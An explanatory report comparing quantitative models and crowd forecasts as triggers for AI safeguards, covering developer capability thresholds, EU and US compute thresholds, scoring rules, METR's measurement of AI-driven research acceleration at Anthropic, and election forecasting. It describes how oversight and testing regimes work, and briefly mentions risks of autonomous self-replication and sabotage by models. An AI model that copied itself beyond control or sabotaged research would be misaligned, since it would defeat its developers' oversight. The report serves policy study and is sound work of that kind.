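# Quantitative models or crowd forecasts for triggering AI safeguards: what the track records show

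## Capability thresholds, forecasting models and forecasting crowds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that requires stronger safeguards than a developer's ordinary ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Strong safeguards take months to build. If a developer starts only after finding that a finished model needs them, it must either hold the model back or release it underprotected. Developers therefore want a signal that a threshold is near. The signal can come from a quantitative model, such as a formula fitted to past test results, or from the pooled judgement of a crowd of forecasters.

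Anthropic faced this decision in February 2025, after testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and even those with the model's help produced plans with critical failures. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* judged the model to be well short of the threshold but reported a "substantial probability" that the next model would need the company's higher tier of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic continued the work it had already begun on that tier, which included classifiers (separate AI models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs) and, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. When Claude Opus 4 was ready in May, Anthropic still did not know whether the new model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating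 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company switched the safeguards on because the model did clearly better on the relevant tests and the need for the higher tier could not be ruled out. Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards later.

OpenAI had less warning in August 2026. After a few days of internal tests on an unreleased model, Astra, and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Broadly, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, further testing had confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra*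 (2026) reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber features, as Fried (2026) had reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Several weeks were enough to strengthen protections partly because OpenAI had been adding to its cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as one level below Critical.

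### Choosing the line, warning and confirming

A signal can help set a capability threshold, indicate that an AI model is approaching it, or establish that the model has crossed it.

Setting a threshold means tying a danger to something measurable. The *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, calls this an "if-then" structure and considers it most useful for risks that have not yet appeared. Training computation is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less of it, so the Forum's *Issue Brief* treats it as an initial filter at best. Forecasts help by estimating when a proposed threshold would be reached, and so how long regulators have to prepare. The essay *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes a halt once AI systems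 succeed half the time at tasks that take a human two months, about as long as a good researcher needs for a paper at a leading conference. The essay estimates that AI systems will reach this threshold in roughly two years if the task length keeps doubling every three and a half months. It acknowledges that the two-month figure is somewhat arbitrary, which the forecast does not change.

Anthropic's February judgement served as a warning. The Frontier Model Forum notes that defences against weapons and cyber risks may need considerable resources and lead time. A test of the finished model comes too late to provide that time. Developers have mostly produced such warnings informally. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a survey of company policies, found that Anthropic's 2025 procedure combined tests with informal predictions of whether a model would cross a threshold before the next round of tests.

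Direct testing is the main way to confirm that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, in which novices attempt a simulated version of a dangerous task with and without the model, and evaluators measure how much more often they succeed with it. A forecast is a poor substitute, because a trend can be right on average and wrong about a particular model. For example, extrapolating to "the next model" would not have distinguished Claude Opus 4 from Claude Sonnet 4, a model of the same generation. Anthropic found substantially greater weapons-related capability in Opus 4, while Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not approach the threshold.

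Tests can be inconclusive too. Anthropic found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI says in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that its assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon. According to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), thresholds are also hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance as events unfold. So testing may well fail to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, as happened with both Opus 4 and Astra. An earlier forecast is most useful in that situation, since a developer whose safeguards are ready can more easily err on the side of caution.

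### Explicit models and crowd signals

An explicit model is a written formula or algorithm that turns stated inputs into a forecast anyone can recompute. A crowd signal is a forecast pooled from many people's judgements through a survey, tournament or market. In practice the two overlap a good deal, because models include human judgements and crowd forecasters use models.

OpenAI's December 2025 outlook on hacking ability, for example, was a human judgement based mainly on a trend line. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard contest in breaking into practice systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI said that it expected future models to continue on this trajectory and that it would plan as though each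 one could reach its "High" level.

A straight line through the two scores rises 49 points every three months and predicts an impossible 125% for the following February. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two scores predicts 96%. The data don't determine which curve to use, so a person has to choose. A person also has to decide whether a general model and a specialised coding model belong on the same curve, and whether the exercise measures the danger at all. Writing the trend down as a formula lets everyone see these choices and argue with them.

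Crowds also contain people who extrapolate the same charts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for pooling opinions: people hold different information, and their individual errors partly cancel. Errors cancel best when they are independent, so if most of the crowd has read the same trend off the same graph, pooling removes little of the shared mistake. The paper describes crowds as particularly useful where historical data are scarce, which is often the case with a new AI capability.

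### How many opinions become one number

Surveys usually report the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. If five experts expect some capability in 2028, 2030, 2033, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2033, but the one distant guess pulls the average to 2046. The median is less sensitive to outliers, but it also hides the spread, and a developer that needs a long lead time may care more about the expert who said 2028.

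In a forecasting tournament, people state probabilities on many questions, update them as news comes in and receive scores once the answers are known. The organisers then combine the forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a simple method, taking the median of the latest 11 forecasts from different people. The Good Judgment Project, which won a series of geopolitical tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, used a more complex one. Atanasov and colleagues report that it kept only the more recent forecasts and weighted people by their record, so that in its ordinary teams the most accurate forecaster counted about 16 times as much as the median one. It then pushed the average p away from 50% with the formula pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence, which leaves a plain average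 too close to 50%. If one person says 40% and another 10%, the average is 25%; with a = 1.5, the value for those ordinary teams, the published forecast becomes 16%. The project estimated these settings from earlier seasons, so its crowd forecasts depended partly on an explicit model.

A prediction market produces a probability through trading. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.30 implies a probability of about 30%. Traders who think the price is too low buy, which raises the price. With few traders, the price can become outdated, so some markets use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. In the project's play-money version, buying 100 shares moved the price of a new contract from $50 to $59.87 out of $100. On 147 questions in the tournament's third season, markets with this program were more accurate than markets where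 people traded only with each other, and the advantage was clearest on questions with few traders.

Who takes part seems to matter more than whether they forecast through a market or a team tournament. Atanasov and colleagues compared the two mechanisms on 136 questions and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Small groups of superforecasters, people whose earlier results had put them in the top 2%, had errors about 21% lower than crowds three times their size. The project did not assign the superforecasters to markets or teams at random, which somewhat weakens the comparison between the two mechanisms. The time scale is a larger worry for AI, because half of the tournament's questions closed within 82 days and AI safeguards may require warnings much further ahead.

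### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score measures error in probability forecasts. For each event, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), square it, and average over all events. Lower is better. Here are two forecasters and three events:

| Event | Outcome | Forecaster A | Squared gap | Forecaster B | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
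| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.18** | | **0.16** |

A came closer on two events out of three and still lost, because squaring makes one confident miss expensive. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some researchers, Atanasov and colleagues among them, add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" separately, which gives a scale from 0 to 2 and doubles the figures for yes-or-no questions.)

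A little algebra shows why forecasters trust this measure and where it misleads. If an event's true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters gain nothing by misstating their probabilities. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) explains. Forecasters can't control the second term, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so easy questions give everyone good scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 rare events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events but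 does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses averages about 0.1, and so appears to be the stronger forecaster. Threshold crossings may well be rare events with grave consequences, and the first forecaster is more useful for predicting those.

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should occur. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that a low Brier score does not guarantee calibration. Calibration alone is also of little use for warnings. If one in ten possible threshold crossings happens in a given year, a forecaster who says 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but never warns anyone. A useful warning also needs discrimination, meaning higher probabilities for events that happen than for those that do not. The superforecasters' advantage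 was entirely in discrimination. In Atanasov and colleagues' breakdown of the team tournaments, elite and ordinary crowds had almost identical calibration errors (0.009 and 0.008), but the elite crowds scored 0.44 on discrimination, where higher is better, and the ordinary crowds scored 0.37.

Many forecasts are ranges for a quantity, such as next month's hospital admissions or the length of task an AI can complete. Epidemiologists mostly score these with the weighted interval score, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) sets out and *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the field's de facto standard. Each range's score is its width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, so lower scores are better. For a range that should contain the truth 80% of the time, the penalty is ten times the distance of the miss. If one forecaster gives 10 to 20 hours, another gives 5 to 30,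 and the answer is 23, the narrow range scores 10 + 30 = 40 and the wide one 25. If the answer were 15, the narrow range would score 10 and the wide one still 25. The full score is a weighted average over several such ranges, plus a term for the distance between the forecaster's median and the outcome. The counterpart of calibration for ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them.

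### Why a score needs a baseline

It is hard to judge forecasting skill from a Brier score of 0.16 or an interval score of 25 alone. The interval score also depends on the units, so a forecast in minutes scores sixty times worse than the same forecast in hours. The solution is to compare the score with that of a simple baseline on the same questions, such as a forecast that the next value will equal the last or that the trend will continue.

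The choice between these baselines matters in a field that grows quickly. Suppose AI systems can complete four-hour tasks and this length has been doubling every four months. For a year ahead, "no change" predicts 4 hours and the trend predicts 32. If an expert panel predicts 16 and the answer turns out to be 30, the panel has easily beaten "no change" but done much worse than the trend. Beating the trend is the test that matters for choosing a trigger, since the trend takes almost no effort to compute. In the capture-the-flag exercise, "no change" from August would have missed the November score by 49 points, so beating it would have been easy.

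The baseline should also reflect how hard each forecast was to make. An event can be uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled a few hours before, so *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compares each forecast with the market price at that moment. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adjusts the Brier score for each question's estimated difficulty. *EpiFlow* ranks disease forecasts by their scores relative to one another, with a standard statistical time-series model as the baseline. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) reports that even among the top 15 to 20 entrants in a football forecasting contest, about half did worse than someone giving every result equal odds.

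Luck also makes it hard to tell which forecaster is better. *Who has the best probabilities?* shows that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, chance alone gives the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions a standard deviation of up to 0.1/√N. With 100 questions, that is up to 0.01, so the scores have to differ by more than about 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. AI developers have declared far fewer than 100 threshold crossings, so most of the evidence on whether models or crowds forecast better must come from fields with more outcomes to check.

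## What triggers safeguards today

In Europe and the United States, legal duties mostly begin when a developer trains a model with more than a stated amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Company policies instead describe dangerous abilities, and experts decide from tests and other evidence whether a model has them. Both laws and policies use forecasts, mostly as a reason to prepare or to test more closely. One important exception came in November 2026, when Anthropic declared a threshold met because of what it expected from future models.

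### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute suits lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training starts. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is just over the main threshold in the EU's AI Act and about an eighth of the American figure.

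| Rule | Training compute | What it sets off |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Treatment as a general-purpose model, with documentation and copyright duties |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests |
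| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports; above $500 million in annual revenue, also a published safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, but the provider can present evidence that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission's guidelines ask providers to estimate training compute before a large training run begins.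 In that sense, the EU already uses an explicit quantitative model as a trigger, though a very simple one that only multiplies quantities the developer has planned.

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California then adopted the same figure in SB 53. The law counts compute used in later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run, and it covers developers that have started such a run but not finished it. Large developers covered by the law must publish a framework that includes the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. They choose where to set those thresholds and how to test for them.

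Compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and both jurisdictions provide for revising their thresholds. The Commission can amend the EU threshold. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and recommend updates to the legislature.

### The forecasts in the EU Code of Practice

The EU also asks for forecasts of capability. Developers can choose to follow its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter must divide each systemic risk into tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

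The Code lets developers give these estimates as time ranges or probability distributions, and requires them to explain their assumptions and uncertainties. Developers may draw on aggregate forecasts, surveys and estimates made jointly with other providers. A company could meet the requirement with a fitted trend, a poll of its engineers or a forecasting tournament.

The estimate is for planning. If a developer forecasts that one of its models will reach a tier in March and a model reaches it in January, the safeguards are due in January. The Code separately asks developers to set "trigger points" for lighter tests during a model's development, which they can define by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. Reaching a trigger point leads to a test, and the results inform the decision about safeguards.

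### How companies stopped relying on compute intervals

The large developers' first policies also used compute to decide when to test models. Anthropic's required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

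Anthropic added a safety buffer to its testing interval: its tests were meant to flag a model while it still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold increase between tests, a model that had just passed one round should still have been below the threshold at the next. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and a sixfold increase just under ten. If growth doubles in speed, to 81-fold a year, those times shrink to less than four months and about five. A rule based on effective compute therefore makes testing more frequent when progress speeds up, which a calendar rule does not, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to build safeguards.

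The buffer proved hard to apply. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). Staff could not predict the margin with confidence, so they had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect test results. It still tested after each fourfold increase, but it extended the alternative interval, based on improvements made after initial training, from three months to six because staff had been rushing the tests.

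The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has no compute interval. Anthropic instead publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that one in internal use poses significantly greater risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic also stopped listing the exact controls that future capability levels would require, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low.

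OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels in each tracked area. Models that reach "High" need safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development. Automated tests have indicative thresholds, and a result above one can lead to slower, more expensive studies by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

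DeepMind makes the most explicit use of early warnings. The September 2025 version of its framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold far enough below each one that a model should not reach the critical level before the next round of tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but might do so in the foreseeable future, and it increased its work on safeguards. Anthropic made a comparable change in 2024, turning its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help) into a checkpoint. If a model reached the checkpoint, stronger safeguards would no longer be required automatically, but Anthropic would test the model further and prepare safeguards faster.

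An alert threshold still depends on a forecast of how much a model could improve between two rounds of testing. If a test score typically rises by 15 points between rounds and the critical level corresponds to 80, the alert should be set at 65 or lower. If the next model gains 30 points, the score could go from below 65 to above 80 in one round, and an alert at 65 would come too late.

### The biological weapons decisions of 2025

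Anthropic made its precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4 because its policy had, since October 2024, required the company to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, and the tests of Opus 4 could not show this. The company's February forecast affected only how early staff prepared the safeguards. Experts designed the trials and judged what the results meant for a real attempt to build a weapon.

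OpenAI reached its first "High" rating in biology by a similar route. In February 2025, it reported in its safety results for deep research, its research tool, that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It expected the trend to carry them over the threshold soon. In June it said it was preparing for models at the High level, and on 17 July it first treated a system as High. The system was ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help novices in this way, and described the rating as precautionary.

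In both cases, people saw a rising trend and gave an early warning, and the companies followed a precautionary rule when testing was inconclusive. Neither company published a formula behind its forecast or a probability that someone could later score, so it is hard to tell how good the forecasts were. Both companies also acted before they knew whether the threshold had been crossed, so their decisions do not show that the warnings were right.

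### A threshold defined by the speed of progress

A test of dangerous knowledge can examine one model at a time, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on how fast a series of models is improving. The company worries that AI systems could speed up the development of their successors so much that other dangers would arrive before anyone was ready.

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By February 2026 it had become difficult to confidently rule out that new models had this ability, and Anthropic acknowledged that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the level but published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

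The rewritten policy of February 2026 described the threshold as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer either to progress in AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. The July version no longer mentions 2018–2024. According to Anthropic's policy, a model can now meet the threshold by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Otherwise, three conditions must hold:

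- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be double the fastest it has observed without them over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
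- Continuing the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means squaring the yearly growth factor. In the policy's example, a baseline of ninefold growth in effective compute becomes 81-fold (9 × 9). The July revision also clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress without those tools would be far slower. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

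OpenAI's framework measures something similar but sets a higher threshold. One of its two tests for "Critical" self-improvement is met when a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration has already lasted for months by the time anyone can measure it. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", avoids this delay because a forecast can also meet the threshold.

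Crossing Anthropic's threshold calls for ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of AI development that AI systems search for threats, and outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that its models will not cause catastrophic harm, but it does not promise to meet that standard if other developers do not. Crossing the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic commits to delaying it only in certain situations, for example if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model at this level.

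### METR's measurement of AI research at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data on test results, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

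The published estimate rests mainly on a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

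These ranges extend well above and below two, so the fitted trend alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but under the policy the baseline should be progress made with little help from AI. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in that earlier period and by 19 points a year since, a ratio of 1.9. If AI contributed one of those 10 points, the proper baseline is 9 and the ratio is 2.1.

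Working out what caused the acceleration took more human judgement. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, but called this figure substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The evidence also included staff surveys, which METR had reason to treat with care. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of staff on their use of AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the small sample, the framing of the questions and its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

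Even accurate answers about productivity would need to be converted into growth in effective compute, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was writing in a personal capacity. Effective compute grows through more computation and better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, each contributes a factor of three a year. If computation keeps growing threefold, 81-fold growth in effective compute requires a factor of 27 from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast as before (27 = 3³). Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experimental computing matter equally, research output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output with the same computing power takes nine times the labour.

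Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would at first take a four- to ninefold increase in labour, and perhaps a tenfold increase by now, because easy discoveries run out faster. Anthropic staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold, which is surprisingly close. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumed importance of labour and the staff figure may be inflated. Still, both figures show why a report that researchers work twice as fast would fall far short of the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

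Expert expectations had been lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Estimates from the capabilities index rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once the newest internal models were included. This one case favours measuring the trend over relying on expert expectations, provided the measurement includes unreleased models.

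### Anthropic's decision in November 2026

Anthropic had published its own estimate in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. With uncertainty this large,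 the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, and the outcome of a rule based on it will depend on who does the analysis.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic changed its position within weeks, using the company's filings for its stock market listing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the safety report for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, concluded with some uncertainty that the model itself had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had determined the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

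This is the clearest case so far of a forecast formally triggering a company's threshold, but outsiders cannot check the forecast, even if it came from an explicit forecasting model. The filing does not name the future models behind the forecast, and it gives neither a size nor a date for the acceleration they are supposed to bring. Anthropic had shown METR forecasts for a future model but did not allow METR to discuss them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

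On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI, a period that could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). The company also delayed its next model by six weeks, to January, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei presents these actions as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes. The scaling policy requires neither the waiting period nor the delay, so the announcement is poor evidence of what crossing the threshold would trigger by itself.

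### A framework that forecasts the crossing

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy template for companies whose AI models are not yet among the most capable, gives quantitative models a larger role. A company using it would run cheap public benchmarks and compare the scores with thresholds set well below the level of human experts or leading AI models. It would also fit scaling laws, formulas that relate performance to training compute, to forecast how much compute its AI models would need to exceed each threshold.

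Suppose models trained with 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP score 20% and 35% on a biology benchmark, and the threshold is 50%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP will reach the threshold. The company can look up when it plans a training run of that size. Under METR's template, staff would regularly send such forecasts to the chief executive and the rest of the company, and discuss them with an outside auditor every three to six months.

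At this stage the forecast only helps the company prepare, and a test score triggers the stricter measures. From then on, scaling laws help determine how much further the company may train. Before each large increase in scale, it must write a safety case, a structured argument based on test results, scaling laws and records of the model's behaviour. The case must show that the next increase will not take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve it. The company must stop training at the limit the approved case allows. It must also repeat the full tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.

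This resembles Anthropic's old buffer and has the same problem, since Anthropic found it could not predict such margins with confidence. METR's template partly compensates by requiring a company to add the safeguards or stop if its staff cannot rule out a dangerous capability, so an uncertain forecast leads to more caution. But the template leaves most threshold values blank, and companies would have to choose them before anyone could test how well the forecasts work.

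### No market or forecasting panel as a formal trigger

None of these laws and frameworks uses a prediction market price or an outside panel's forecast as a formal trigger. The EU Code of Practice comes closest to recognising such signals, because it lets developers consider surveys and aggregate forecasts when they estimate their timelines. METR's template gives an outside auditor access to a company's forecasts but does not call for independent ones. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers comment on the company's reasoning after it has written its risk report.

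Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of outside experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can respond by demanding information, evaluating the model or designating it as a systemic risk. The panel assesses existing models, and the Act does not require panel members to give probabilities or anyone to score their judgements afterwards.

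## Elections: betting markets against statistical models

Elections provide the longest record of quantitative models and crowds forecasting the same events. Prediction markets did better than statistical models on the 2024 US presidential race, and the best models did better than markets on control of Congress in 2026. Each result is only weak evidence of which method is more accurate in general, but the details show where each method tends to fail.

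A poll-based model starts by averaging polls, usually giving more weight to recent and larger ones. Many models blend this average with "fundamentals" such as economic growth and the president's approval rating, which matter most early in a campaign, when polls predict the result poorly. The model then simulates the election thousands of times, adding random errors to the estimates each time, and counts how often each candidate wins.

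A model has to treat these errors as correlated, because whatever makes polls wrong in Michigan probably makes them wrong in Wisconsin too. Suppose a candidate needs to win three states and leads by one point in each. If polling errors have a standard deviation of four points, the candidate has about a 60% chance in any one state. The chance of winning all three is about 22% (0.6³) if the errors are independent, and about 60% if all three states share the same error. Modellers have few past elections from which to estimate the correlation, so two careful modellers can get quite different probabilities from the same polls.

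A $10,000 bet moves a market price more than a $10 bet, so the price is not a plain average of opinions. Traders can also use any information they like, including the models. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) points out that most models are backward-looking. Their builders choose the variables in advance and test them on earlier elections.

### The profits of a trader who believes a model

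*Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts of the November 2024 US elections from three statistical models and one betting market. The models were from FiveThirtyEight, The Economist and Silver Bulletin, forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter. The market was Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange and the only one that listed a broad range of contests from early August until election day. The comparison covered the presidency, the national popular vote, 15 competitive states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races.

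A common way to score such forecasts is to average their daily Brier scores over the campaign. Sethi and colleagues reject this method because it can reward a flawed model. If a flaw raises a candidate's forecast probability for a few weeks and then lets it fall back, anyone who understands the flaw can predict the fall. The average score still improves if that candidate wins.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) describes such a movement in Silver Bulletin's 2024 forecast. Candidates usually rise in the polls after their party's convention, so Silver's model cut Kamala Harris's polling averages by one or two points in the weeks after hers. Her polls stayed flat, so the adjustment lowered her forecast. Donald Trump's probability drifted up for two weeks and then back down, while no market price or competing model moved in the same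 way. Because Trump won, the drift improved the model's average score.

Sethi and colleagues instead imagine a trader who believes a model and bets on the market accordingly. If the model gives a candidate a 60% chance and the contract costs $0.55, the trader expects to gain 5 cents and buys. The trader changes position when the forecast changes. They judge the model by how much money the trader makes.

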